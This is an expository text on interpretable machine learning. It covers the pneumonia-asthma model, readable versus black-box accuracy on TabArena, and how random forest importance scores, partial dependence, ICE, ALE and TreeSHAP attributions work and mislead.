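*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) gives more of the history behind the pneumonia model in Lipton's account. In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. But a program that learned rules from the same data produced a rule that patients with asthma were at lower risk.

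The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. In an invented example, 5% of asthmatic patients die in intensive care, 20% would die at home, and 10% of other patients die. A model trained on these records would give asthmatic patients a 5% risk of death. If a hospital used the model to decide which low-risk patients to send home, it would send asthmatic patients home first, and their risk would rise to 20%.

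Testing the model on new records from the same hospitals wouldn't have revealed the danger, because the asthmatic patients in those records had also received intensive care. A model that predicts lower risk for patients with asthma does better on that test than one that doesn't.

The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients and chose logistic regression, even though it was less accurate. They could have corrected how the network treated asthma, but they knew about that problem only because of the readable rules, and they couldn't tell what else the network had learned.

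Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model with pair terms on data from about 14,000 pneumonia patients. Its AUC, the chance that it assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest. The asthma term lowered the predicted risk, as did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps for similar reasons.

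Doctors could set the asthma term to zero, or raise it, without affecting any other term. Deleting the asthma column before training would be less safe, because the program might learn the same pattern from inputs correlated with asthma. Deciding whether to edit the term required knowledge of how hospitals treat asthma, which the graph didn't show.

### Rudin's argument and the size of the gap

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Rudin argued that nobody should use an unreadable model for decisions about bail or medical treatment if a readable one performs as well. The usual alternative is to explain the unreadable model afterwards with a simpler one. Rudin pointed out that such an explanation must be wrong in some cases, since otherwise it could replace the model. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it's wrong in the other 10%,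 and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

She also denied that readable models are generally less accurate when the data's columns are meaningful. Her main example was COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will be arrested again. On data from one Florida county, a list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offenses was about as accurate as COMPAS.

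TabArena allows a broader check. Its scores are Elo ratings, as in chess, calculated from how often one method beats another on the same data. A default random forest has 1,000 points, and a lead of 400 points means an expected win rate of 91%. A second measure, improvability, is the percentage by which the best method's error on a data set is lower than the error of the method in question. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, reproduce a leaderboard with 99 entries:

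| Method | Elo, all 51 data sets | Elo, 38 classification | Elo, 13 regression | Average improvability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1957 | 1920 | 2395 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1411 | 1416 | 1515 | 17.1% |
| EBM | 1254 | 1302 | 1150 | 20.6% |
| Random forest | 1173 | 1185 | 1183 | 22.7% |
| Linear or logistic regression | 988 | 1070 | 435 | 33.8% |

All of these except Kumo-Tabular are tuned and combine several versions of the model. Based on the ratings, LightGBM should beat the EBM about 71% of the time overall, 66% when the task is to predict a class and 89% when it is to predict a number. The last figure is the least certain because it rests on only 13 data sets.

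A method can win often but only by small margins, so the last column is a better guide to how much accuracy is lost. If these averages applied to a data set where the best method had an error of 100, LightGBM would have an error of about 121, the EBM 126 and the linear model 151. Replacing boosted trees with additive curves therefore raises error by around 4% on average, while replacing them with a linear model raises it by about 25%. The random forest, which Breiman gave an A+ for prediction, now ranks below the EBM.

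The larger gap in accuracy is between all these methods and tabular foundation models, which are neural networks that developers train in advance on a great many tables. A user supplies past cases along with a new one, and the network predicts the new case's outcome without further training. It produces no weights or curves for the user's data set. By the same calculation as before, Kumo-Tabular would have an error of about 105, compared with the EBM's 126.

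This gap is recent. The EBM's improvability was 14.4% in Erickson and colleagues' first leaderboard, from June 2025, and has since risen mainly because newer models have lowered the best errors. Cheng and colleagues work for a company with its own model on the list, but their figures largely match those in a competing report, *TabFM* (2026). The model introduced in that report scores 1785 there and 1781 in Cheng and colleagues' results.

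These numbers probably overstate slightly how accurate a readable EBM is. Erickson and colleagues trained each model on eight overlapping portions of the data and combined the results. When the task is to predict a number, the average of eight additive models is still additive, so its curves are easy to draw, but averaging eight probabilities generally doesn't give an additive model. The leaderboards also don't include rule lists, scoring systems or small optimized trees, which may well lose more accuracy.

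### Does a simple model have to exist?

Rudin also argued on theoretical grounds that when the set of near-optimal models is large, it's likely to contain a simple one. Suppose the best complicated model is wrong in 20% of cases, we're willing to accept 21%, and for every complicated model there's a simple one that disagrees with it in at most 1% of cases. Then the simple model closest to the best one is wrong in at most 21% of cases. A large and varied set improves the chances, because a simple model only has to be close to one of its members.

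The argument depends mainly on the second assumption, because even an enormous set can contain only complicated models. It works best when outcomes are partly a matter of chance. No model can predict the chance part, so many models have about the same error. Babbar and colleagues cite proofs that competitive simple models exist for noisy tabular data.

Their own results are consistent with this. On a data set about people released from prison, where much depends on chance, falling rule lists had an error of 31.1%, falling trees 30.5% and ordinary small trees 30.4%. On a data set of car ratings, which a fixed set of rules had produced, the lists had an error of 37.6% and both kinds of tree 14.1%. Restricting the model to a list added little error when the outcome was noisy, but much more when there was an exact pattern to find. Two data sets are too few to prove the point, and neither comparison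 includes an unreadable model.

TabArena suggests that the optimism has limits. On average, the EBM's error is too high for a near-optimal set that allows errors up to 5%, or even 20%, above the best known. Still, a version of the EBM came first on two of the 51 data sets in the first leaderboard, although no linear model came first on any. A hospital or court that wants to know how much accuracy it would lose with a readable model has to try one on its own data.

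### When the inputs have no meaning

Rudin's claim about accuracy applies to data whose columns have a meaning. TabArena has the same restriction, since Erickson and colleagues excluded data from images, text and audio, including at least 16 data sets of handwritten digits or letters. A linear model can use pixels as inputs, but a weight on one pixel is no more helpful than a decision tree's question about that pixel. The digit tree in Bai and colleagues' experiment shows how much accuracy a readable model can lose when its inputs are pixels.

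For images, Rudin recommends neural networks with a readable last step. One such network identifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training pictures and adding up the similarities. A person can see which parts the network matched and how much each match contributed. But the earlier layers calculate the similarities, so the person can't predict which parts of a new picture will match.

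Marques-Silva objects to the argument even for ordinary tables. He equates interpretability with explanations that are short and contain nothing superfluous, and says that trees and rule lists often fail to provide them. In his list above, for example, the rule that applies can leave out facts on which the prediction depends. This is a serious problem for someone who wants to know why a bank turned them down. It matters less for predicting what the model will do, because a person who works through the rules in order will always reach the model's prediction, even if they can't explain it briefly.

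## What do a forest's importance scores measure?

To work out a random forest's prediction by hand, you have to follow a path through every tree. With 100 trees and ten questions on each path, that's 1,000 questions for one patient, and no single path determines the prediction.

The reason to give up the readable path is that averaging makes predictions more stable. Correcting one record was enough to change the first question in the clinic's tree. Suppose a tree's estimate of a house price varies by about $20,000 (one standard deviation), depending on which past sales happen to be in its data. If 100 trees made independent errors, most of the errors would cancel, and the average would vary by only $2,000. But trees grown on similar data make similar errors. If each tree's prediction has variance σ² and any two trees have correlation ρ, the variance of the average of *B* trees is

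ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / *B*

With ρ = 0.3, the average of 100 trees still varies by about $11,000. Adding more trees hardly helps, because only the second term shrinks. A forest program therefore considers only a few random features at each question, which makes the trees less alike and lowers ρ, but averaging still can't remove errors that all the trees share.

In a single tree, a feature's position gives some idea of its influence. *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2007) points out that a forest has no such position to look at. People therefore summarize the forest with importance scores, which are numbers that indicate how much the model relies on each feature.

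### Two ways to score a feature

The program makes each tree's resample by drawing a case at random, putting it back, and repeating until it has drawn as many cases as the data contain. Some cases are drawn several times and others never are. With *n* cases, the chance that a given case is never drawn is (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ, or about 37% unless *n* is very small. The cases left out of a tree's resample are its out-of-bag cases. In a forest of 100 trees, about 37 are grown without a given case, so their predictions for that case are a fair test. *ShadowVIMP* (2026) describes how a forest program averages the errors of these predictions over all cases to estimate the error on new data without a separate test set.

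The first standard score, impurity importance, comes from the growing of the trees. Each question lowers the impurity of the group it divides, and the score credits that decrease to the feature in the question:

impurity importance of feature *j* = (1/*B*) Σ (*n*ₛ / *n*) · Δₛ

The sum covers every question *s* about feature *j* in all *B* trees. Here *n*ₛ is the number of cases that reach the question, and Δₛ is the impurity before it minus the weighted average impurity after it. In the clinic's three-leaf tree, all ten patients reach the fever question, which lowers the impurity from 0.50 to 0.32, so fever scores 0.18. Half the patients reach the cough question, which lowers their impurity from 0.32 to 0, so cough scores half of 0.32, or 0.16.

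Permutation importance, the other standard score, comes from running the finished model on altered data:

permutation importance of feature *j* = accuracy − accuracy after shuffling the values of *j*

A model that uses only the fever question predicts "ill" for the five patients with a fever and "well" for the other five. It is right for eight of the ten, an accuracy of 0.80. To measure the importance of fever, we shuffle the ten fever answers among the patients. Half the answers are "fever", so every patient has an even chance of a correct prediction, and the expected accuracy is 0.50. The score for fever is the drop in accuracy, 0.30. Breiman's version for forests shuffles the answers within each tree's out-of-bag cases and averages the results over the trees. Shuffling also works with other measures of error and with any kind of model, including boosted trees and neural networks.

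The clinic's two equally good trees have these scores:

| | Fever, impurity | Cough, impurity | Fever, shuffling | Cough, shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever first | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Cough first | 0.225 | 0.125 | 0.30 | 0.16 |

The impurity scores differ because they depend on the order of the questions. The permutation scores depend only on the predictions, which are the same for both trees.

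These numbers aren't enough to predict what either tree would do with a new patient. They don't show whether a fever makes "ill" more or less likely, or that the trees predict "ill" only when there is also a cough. A partial dependence plot shows the direction of a feature's effect. An analyst sets the feature to the same value for every case, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values. If all ten patients had a fever, the tree would predict "ill" for the eight who cough, and if none had a fever, it would predict "ill" for nobody. The plot still wouldn't show that the effect of fever depends on cough.

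### Features with many possible values

Suppose the clinic adds each patient's record number to the data as a category. A question that puts five record numbers on one side and five on the other can separate the ill from the well perfectly. Its impurity decrease is 0.50, compared with 0.18 for fever, but it's useless for a new patient.

Strobl and colleagues tested how far this problem extends to less extreme features. They simulated 120 cases with one continuous feature and four categorical ones, which had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories, and decided each outcome by a simulated coin flip. None of the features could predict the outcome, so all five should have received equal scores. Across 1,000 runs, however, impurity importance strongly favored the continuous feature and those with many categories. A feature with more categories offers more ways to divide the cases, so at least one division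 is more likely to look good by chance. Two categories allow only one division, four allow seven, and 20 allow more than half a million.

They then made the outcome depend on the two-category feature alone. Even when one category had a 30% chance of the outcome and the other 70%, impurity importance failed to single it out. Permutation importance did better, but it often ranked a useless feature first when the effect was weaker. The table shows how often the informative feature got the highest permutation score, where guessing would give 20%:

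| Chance of the outcome in the two categories | Standard forest | Corrected forest |
|---|---|---|
| 45% and 55% | 19% | 37% |
| 40% and 60% | 41% | 73% |
| 35% and 65% | 70% | 94% |
| 30% and 70% | 93% | 99% |

The corrected forest chooses the feature for each question with a statistical test that accounts for the number of categories. It also grows each tree on a subsample without repeated cases, because repeating cases exaggerates patterns that arose by chance. In this simulation the corrected forest was also more accurate, with an error rate of 34% at the strongest effect, compared with 40% for the uncorrected forest. But an analyst has to grow a new forest to use this method, and the new forest's scores don't apply to the one already in use.

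An easier remedy is to keep the forest and calculate permutation importance on held-out data, either the out-of-bag cases or a separate test set. This takes more computing than impurity importance, which needs almost none once the trees are built, and a separate test set leaves fewer cases for training. Permutation importance is free of the bias toward features with many split points only on average, although *Predictive Feature Generation and Selection Using Process Data* (2019) describes it as simply free of that bias. In the coin-flip simulation, the mean permutation scores were close to zero for all five features, but the scores of the 20-category feature varied most from run to run, so it could easily look important in a single analysis. Strobl and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation with different random shuffles before interpreting the scores.

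In *The revival of the Gini importance?*, Nembrini, König and Wright (2018) correct the impurity score for those who need its speed. They report that the corrected version removes the bias caused by the number of categories and is almost as fast as the original.

### Two columns with the same information

Suppose the clinic's software stores the fever answer in two identical columns, A and B. A forest has 101 trees, each with a single question, and 51 of them ask about A while 50 ask about B. Every tree has an accuracy of 0.80, and so does the forest. (This ignores the small differences between resamples.) The importance of each column then depends on the method:

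| Method | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle one column and average the loss over the trees | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Shuffle one column and take the forest's majority vote | 0.30 | 0 |
| Grow a new forest without the column | 0 | 0 |

Averaging over the trees splits the importance between the copies, so a third copy would lower each score to about 0.10. With a majority vote, A gets all the importance, because the 51 trees that use it outvote the other 50 whenever the columns disagree. In the last row, the new forest uses the remaining copy. An analyst who saw the two zeros and deleted both columns would lose all information about fever.

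The remedy is to test related features as a group. Shuffling A and B together, so that they stay identical, gives the pair a score of 0.30. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) say the most reliable check they know of for credit hidden in this way is to remove or shuffle pairs of features jointly and then retrain the model. The computation required grows quickly, since 40 features form 780 pairs.

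### Pregnant men

Shuffling can also raise the scores of correlated features. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. The training data contain no pregnant men, so the model's predictions for them are extrapolations, and the errors in those predictions count toward the importance of pregnancy.

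They traced how this happens in a forest with two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, which had a correlation of 0.9. The outcome was *x*₁ plus a little noise, and *x*₂ had no effect. Because the features rise and fall together, the 200 training cases lie along a diagonal, with none in the corner where *x*₁ is high and *x*₂ is low. Each tree still has a leaf that covers this corner. In some trees that leaf also contains cases from the high end of the diagonal, so it correctly predicts a high outcome. In others it contains cases from the low end and wrongly predicts a low one. Shuffling *x*₂ moves many cases into this corner and the opposite one, which is also empty, and changes their predictions, so *x*₂ gets credit despite having no effect.

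In a larger simulation, the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features. Features 1 to 5 all had a weight of 1, and only features 1 and 2 were correlated. Forests and neural networks ranked those two above the other three, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. Linear models kept the correct order. When no features were correlated, all three kinds of model got the order right.

The inflated score is partly right, because the forest's predictions in the empty corner do depend on *x*₂. That matters to someone who wants to know what the forest would predict for a very unusual case, but the score is misleading as a description of how the forest makes predictions for ordinary cases.

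One remedy is conditional permutation, which shuffles a feature only among cases that are similar in other respects, for example shuffling pregnancy only among women of about the same age. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues developed a version for forests in *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (2008), after finding two reasons why correlated features score too high. Trees tend to choose such features as they grow, and unrestricted shuffling raises their scores further. The drawback of conditional permutation is that an analyst needs enough similar cases, or a second model that predicts the feature from the others.

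Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) build such a model in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. They convert each feature to a bell-curve scale according to its rank, predict it from the other features, shuffle only the part that the prediction missed, and convert the result back to the original units. The new values can't go outside the feature's observed range. They also prove that the altered cases follow the same distribution as the real ones if correlations on the bell-curve scale capture all the dependence between features, though real data may not meet that condition.

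They tried this on 506 housing records from Boston, using a linear model that included a term for every pair of features. With unrestricted shuffling, ZN, the share of land zoned for large lots, had the highest score, about 220 in squared error. The variance of the house values is about 84, so the model did far worse on the shuffled data than if it had predicted the average value for every house. With their restricted shuffling, ZN's score was 0.72. The random forest's scores changed much less, probably because a tree predicts averages of outcomes in its training data and can't produce a value outside their range.

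Conditional permutation also changes what the score means, because it measures only what a feature adds to the others. Borgonovo and colleagues calculated the conditional score for Hooker and Mentch's ten-feature formula itself, without a trained model that could extrapolate badly. A correlation of 0.9 between two features lowered each one's score from 0.167 to 0.033. Their weights in the formula did not change, but most of the information in each was now available from the other.

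Whether a conditional score is an improvement depends on the purpose. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* (2010) argues that the higher scores given to correlated features can be useful in genetics, where correlated markers may help researchers find the variant that matters. A conditional score would lower the importance of those markers.

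An analyst can avoid impossible cases by refitting the model without the feature and measuring how much accuracy falls. This means training another model for every feature. Hooker and Mentch used a close variant on hourly bicycle rentals. For each of 14 features, they shuffled its values and grew a new forest on the shuffled data, which kept the number of features the same. Temperature was important by the ordinary out-of-bag score but quite unimportant when the forest was retrained, presumably because other features contained much of the same information.

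### What this forest uses

People often treat an importance score as the answer to three different questions: what this model uses, what any good model would have to use, and what causes the outcome. Permutation importance comes closest to answering the first, but it measures how much a feature improves accuracy, and a model can use features that don't improve it. In the coin-flip simulation, the standard forest often split on the 20-category feature, yet that feature's average permutation score was near zero. Changing the feature could still change a prediction, so a person who ignored it because of its score would sometimes be wrong about the forest's output. An analyst who wants to know how a feature affects the predictions can shuffle its values and measure how much the predictions change, whether or not they become less accurate.

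Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) observe in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* that refitting without a feature compares two models, so it can't show how much either one relies on that feature. Column A scores zero when an analyst refits the forest without it, even if it decides every vote in the original forest.

All of these scores are also averages over many cases. How much a feature contributed to one patient's prediction requires a separate calculation.

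### What any good model must use

Fisher and colleagues express a model's reliance on a feature as a ratio:

reliance of model *f* on feature *j* = (expected loss of *f* with *j* scrambled) / (expected loss of *f*)

A reliance of 1 means that scrambling the feature leaves the model's loss unchanged, and 2 means that the loss doubles. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance among near-optimal models of a given kind. If the upper end is close to 1, no good model of that kind relies much on the feature, and an analyst can drop it with little increase in loss. If the lower end is well above 1, every good model of that kind relies on the feature.

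For the clinic's data with the duplicated fever column, the best three-leaf trees use cough and one copy of fever. Scrambling cough raises the error rate from 0.10 to 0.26 in each of these trees, so the reliance on cough is always 2.6. In the trees that use column A, scrambling it raises the error rate to 0.40, a reliance of 4, but in the trees that use B, the reliance on A is 1. The reliance on each column therefore ranges from 1 to 4. A good tree must use one of the two columns, but it can be either one. Scrambling both columns together gives a reliance of 4 for every tree.

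For small trees, a program can list the near-optimal set and calculate each tree's reliance on a feature directly. Fisher and colleagues worked out efficient methods for linear models and some more flexible ones, but left neural networks as an open problem. They also used the method to study COMPAS, a proprietary program used by courts. They couldn't inspect it, so they examined a large class of models that reproduced its scores fairly well, and concluded that race, sex and stand-ins for them were probably not the dominant factors. That conclusion assumes that at least one of their good models relies on these features as much as COMPAS does.

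The range also depends on which features are in the data. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2026) shows this with credit records from FICO, an American credit-scoring company. The share of a person's accounts that carry a balance looked important when it was the only feature in the models, but not after other features were added. Unrecorded features could change the result again.

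Their method, UNIVERSE, widens the range to allow for this. Suppose income is missing from the data, and the true pattern of repayment follows one rule for people with high incomes and another for people with low incomes. Each rule will make mistakes if it's applied to everyone. If the analyst can put a limit on how large that error is, both rules must belong to the set of all models with errors up to the limit. The program finds the lowest and highest importance in this set and widens the range for two more reasons: the sample is limited, and a feature's importance under a rule may differ between the group it fits and everyone else. With α as the allowance for sampling error and τ as the allowance for differences between groups, the range is

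[lowest importance − τ − α, highest importance + τ + α]

The program also raises the error limit slightly to account for the limited sample and for the penalty on tree size.

To test this, Donnelly and colleagues made data for which they knew the true importance. They split each of four real data sets in two, fitted a different small tree to each half, replaced the outcomes with the trees' predictions, and hid which half each case came from. The ranges were meant to contain the true importance at least 80% of the time, and they consistently did. But the tests used the true values of the error limit and of τ, which an analyst has to guess in practice.

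Donnelly and colleagues then applied UNIVERSE to a risk score that banks often buy from outside agencies. In the FICO data, the best tree was 71% accurate, and every near-optimal tree relied on the score. Once the set included trees with 68% accuracy, the range for the score's importance extended down to zero, even with τ at zero. They conclude that other features could easily replace the score. That goes further than their result, which shows only that the data don't rule out such a replacement. Someone would still have to find and record features that could replace it.

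### What causes the outcome

A forest trained on the pneumonia records might rely on asthma, and a permutation score could measure that reliance correctly. Every good model using the same columns might rely on it too. Neither finding would mean that asthma protects anyone, since patients with asthma had a lower risk because they received extra care.

Fisher and colleagues give three conditions under which reliance can be interpreted causally. First, the model must match the true average outcome for every combination of inputs. Second, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, who gets the treatment must be unrelated to how they would fare with or without it. Third, each such group must include both treated and untreated patients. If asthma is the "treatment", the pneumonia records fail the second condition if some unrecorded factor affects both asthma and survival. Even if the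 condition holds, the effect of asthma would include the effect of the extra care.

Even when all three conditions hold, reliance doesn't measure the size of an effect. If a treatment changes the outcome by the same amount δ for everyone, a share *p* of patients receives it, and *v* is the variance that the inputs leave unexplained, Fisher and colleagues' formula for squared error reduces to

reliance = 1 + 2*p*(1 − *p*)δ² / *v*

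If a treatment's effect stays the same, the amount by which its importance score exceeds 1 is about 25 times larger when half the patients receive it than when 1% do. A rare poison that harms everyone exposed to it can therefore score lower than a widely used drug with a mild effect.

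## How can an ensemble's predictions be traced to its inputs?

Importance scores leave out the direction of a feature's effect, which a partial dependence plot, like the one for fever in the clinic's data, does show. If *f* is the model and *r*ᵢ holds the values of all the other features for case *i*, the partial dependence on feature *j* at the value *v* is

PDⱼ(*v*) = (1/*n*) Σ *f*(*v*, *r*ᵢ)

Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, developed partial dependence plots to interpret boosted trees, but they work for any model. The plot describes a feature's effect completely if the model adds that effect to the effects of the other features or multiplies it by them.

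In *Greedy Function Approximation*, plots of one feature at a time show the model exactly for one data set but not for another. Trees with two leaves predicted the incomes of 9,409 shopping-mall customers almost as well as larger trees did. A two-leaf tree uses only one feature, so the whole model was a sum of single-feature curves, and each plot showed one of them exactly. For the titanium content of 13,317 garnets, larger trees did clearly better. The predictions hardly changed with the amount of gallium when there was very little zirconium, but changed a lot when there was more. A plot for gallium alone averages over these cases, so Friedman also plotted the two elements jointly.

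### Curves that cancel out

Averaging over the other inputs can completely hide an input's effect. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent fair bits is 1. If we set the first bit to 0, the model outputs 1 when the second bit is 1, which is half the time. If we set it to 1, the model outputs 1 when the second bit is 0, which is also half the time. The partial dependence is 0.5 in both cases, and the same is true of the second bit. Both plots are flat, so a reader would think the model ignored both bits, although its output depends only on them.

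Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves solve this problem by not averaging. An analyst draws one line per case, showing how that case's prediction would change with the feature. In the two-bit example, the line rises from 0 to 1 when the other bit is 0, and falls from 1 to 0 when it is 1. The lines cross, and their average is the flat partial dependence line. Friedman had already suggested drawing a few such curves as a check. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) proposed drawing them for all the cases.

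One of their examples uses a clinical trial in which 156 patients with depression received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. An ensemble of trees was trained to predict each patient's depression score after 15 weeks. The partial dependence on treatment was flat, which suggested that treatment made no difference to the model's predictions. But the individual curves showed that switching treatment changed the prediction by between −3 and +3 points, a spread equal to almost 20% of the observed range of scores. The model generally predicted better results with therapy for married patients and with the drug for unmarried ones.

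These curves describe the model, but they may not describe the patients. The model had 37 background variables for only 156 people, so it could have fitted patterns that arose by chance. Goldstein and colleagues checked for this with a line-up. They simulated 19 data sets in which the treatment had the same effect on everyone, trained a model on each, and mixed the plots with the real one. If nothing distinguished the real plot, a viewer would have a 1 in 20 chance of picking it out. They found the real plot clearly identifiable, but they had seen it before, so a fresh viewer would have made the test more convincing.

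### Inputs that move together

ICE curves, like partial dependence plots, change one feature while keeping the others fixed, so when features are correlated, they include predictions for cases that hardly ever occur, such as pregnant men. Goldstein and colleagues suggest putting a dot on each curve at the case's real value, so that readers can see where the plot has no supporting data.

Averaging the predictions for real cases would avoid impossible combinations, but it mixes up the effects of different features. Suppose a model adds $2,000 to the price of a house for each square meter and $10,000 for each room. Houses of 110 square meters have, on average, half a room more than houses of 100 square meters. The average predicted price is therefore $25,000 higher for the larger houses, but only $20,000 of that comes from the extra area.

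Accumulated local effects, or ALE, get the right answer from realistic cases. The program takes the houses between 100 and 110 square meters and predicts each one's price twice, as if it had 110 square meters and as if it had 100, without changing the number of rooms. The difference is $20,000 every time. It does the same for houses in every other size range, using only the houses in that range, and adds up the average differences. If interval *k* runs from *z*ₖ₋₁ to *z*ₖ and contains *n*ₖ cases,

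ALEⱼ(*v*) = Σₖ (1/*n*ₖ) Σᵢ [*f*(*z*ₖ, *r*ᵢ) − *f*(*z*ₖ₋₁, *r*ᵢ)] − constant

The outer sum covers the intervals up to the one containing *v*, and the inner sum covers the cases in each interval. The constant makes the average effect zero.

In *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, Apley (2016) tested ALE on a tree with 100 leaves, fitted to 200 cases. The two features were closely correlated, and the outcome was *x*₁ + *x*₂². No case combined a low *x*₁ with a high *x*₂, and the tree's predictions for that combination were much too high. Partial dependence included them in its averages, so its curve was too high at low values of *x*₁. The ALE curves were close to the true straight line for *x*₁ and the true parabola for *x*₂. ALE also takes less computation. It needs two predictions per case regardless of the number of intervals, while a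 partial dependence plot with 50 points needs 50 per case.

ALE needs more data because each interval contains only some of the cases. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) found in simulations that ALE was particularly sensitive to sample size. The paper also addressed a dispute over whether to draw these plots from training data, which the model may have overfitted, or from held-out data, which is usually scarcer. Using training data introduced negligible bias, and having more cases mattered more.

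However, ALE curves are still averages. For the model that detects when exactly one of two independent bits is 1, they are as flat as the partial dependence plots. Apley warns against reading one feature's curve on its own when features interact strongly.

Some recent methods divide the cases into regions and plot a separate average for each. In an example from *GRANITE* (2026), partial dependence plots for temperature and humidity differed greatly from averages over real cases where those variables were low or high. After the program split the data by hour and temperature, the two nearly agreed. A reader then has to remember several plots instead of one and know which region a new case belongs to.

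### Dividing up a single prediction

One way to explain a single prediction, such as a forest's estimate that a patient's risk is 40%, is to give each feature a share of the difference between that prediction and the average prediction. The usual rule for setting the shares comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in the early 1950s for dividing a reward among the members of a team.

To apply it, we need a value *v*(*S*) for every set *S* of features, namely the model's expected output when we know only the features in *S*. We then reveal the features one at a time, in some order, and credit each with the change in expected output when we reveal it. The credit depends on the order, so we average over all possible orders. With *d* features, the Shapley value of feature *j* is

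φⱼ = Σ [|*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*!] · [*v*(*S* with *j*) − *v*(*S*)]

where the sum covers every set *S* that doesn't contain *j*, and |*S*| is the number of features in it. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *j*.

Suppose a model outputs 1 when two independent fair bits are both 1 and 0 otherwise, and its input is (1, 1). The expected output is 0.25 before we reveal either bit, 0.5 after we reveal one, and 1 after we reveal both. The first bit gets a credit of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 if we reveal it first and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 if we reveal it second, for an average of 0.375. The second bit gets the same average credit, and the two credits plus the baseline of 0.25 add up to the output of 1.

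*Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) lists four conditions that only the Shapley value satisfies together. The features' credits add up to the total. Two features that always make the same difference get the same credit. A feature that never makes a difference gets zero. If we add two models together, each feature's credit is the sum of its credits in the two models.

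Shapley values also detect what partial dependence missed. For the model that outputs 1 when exactly one bit is 1, each bit gets a credit of 0.25 for the input (1, 0) and −0.25 for the input (1, 1), where the output is 0. The first bit is 1 in both inputs, but its credit changes sign, so a person who saw only the first explanation could easily predict the wrong output for the second input.

### How TreeSHAP avoids checking every set

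With 30 features there are more than a billion sets, so calculating the formula directly is impractical. Shapley values applied to a model's predictions are usually called *SHAP* values, and TreeSHAP calculates them for trees. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Lundberg and colleagues' TreeSHAP algorithm needs a number of steps proportional to *TLD*², where *T* is the number of trees, *L* the number of leaves per tree and *D* the depth. For 100 trees with 32 leaves each and a depth of five, *TLD*² is 80,000.

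A forest averages its trees' outputs, and a boosted model adds them. The fourth condition therefore lets a program find the credits for each tree separately and combine them, which takes less computation. Within a tree, the program can treat each leaf separately and consider only the features on the path to that leaf.

One variant, interventional TreeSHAP, compares the case with a set of reference cases, one at a time. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) shows why this is fast. Imagine building a mixed input by taking some values from the case and the rest from the reference. To reach a given leaf, the mixed input must satisfy every condition on the path. If only the case satisfies a condition, that value has to come from the case, and if only the reference satisfies it, the value has to come from the reference. So, among the features on which the two differ in this way, exactly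 one combination reaches the leaf. If *a* values must come from the case and *b* from the reference, a leaf with output *y* gives

- each of the *a* features a credit of *y* · (*a* − 1)! *b*! / (*a* + *b*)!
- each of the *b* features a credit of −*y* · *a*! (*b* − 1)! / (*a* + *b*)!

If neither the case nor the reference satisfies some condition, no mixture reaches the leaf, and it contributes nothing.

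The model that requires both bits to be 1 has a single leaf with an output of 1. For the input (1, 1), the formulas give these credits:

| Reference case | First bit | Second bit |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The average matches the result from the definition, and the program never had to list the sets.

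The original variant, path-dependent TreeSHAP, needs no reference cases. When a split tests an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that went that way. Friedman had used the same kind of weighting to calculate partial dependence for trees. The weight in Shapley's formula depends only on the size of a feature set, so TreeSHAP also saves computation by keeping running totals by size instead of handling each set separately.

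### What happens to the unknown features

These calculations rely on an unstated assumption about the features. Suppose the two bits are always identical and the model outputs the first one. The input is (1, 1) and the baseline is 0.5. What output should we expect if we know only that the second bit is 1?

We could keep drawing the first bit at random, which breaks the correlation. The expected output then stays at 0.5, so the second bit gets no credit and the first gets 0.5. Or we could keep the correlation and infer that the first bit is also 1, which raises the expected output to 1. Whichever bit we reveal first then gets 0.5, so averaging over the two orders gives each bit 0.25.

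Interventional TreeSHAP breaks the correlation. Its credits are better for predicting what the model will do, because changing the second bit alone would never change the output. Keeping the correlation can give credit to a feature that the model doesn't use. For instance, a bank's model might use income but not sex, and sex would still get credit if the two were correlated. An auditor might want to know about that correlation, but could easily mistake the credit for evidence that the model uses sex.

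Path-dependent TreeSHAP is supposed to keep the correlation, but *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) notes that it does so imperfectly. For the two identical bits, the method assigns credits of 0.5 and 0 if the tree splits only on the first, because the path contains no information about the second. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) traces the problem to an implicit assumption that the features the tree splits on are independent of the others.

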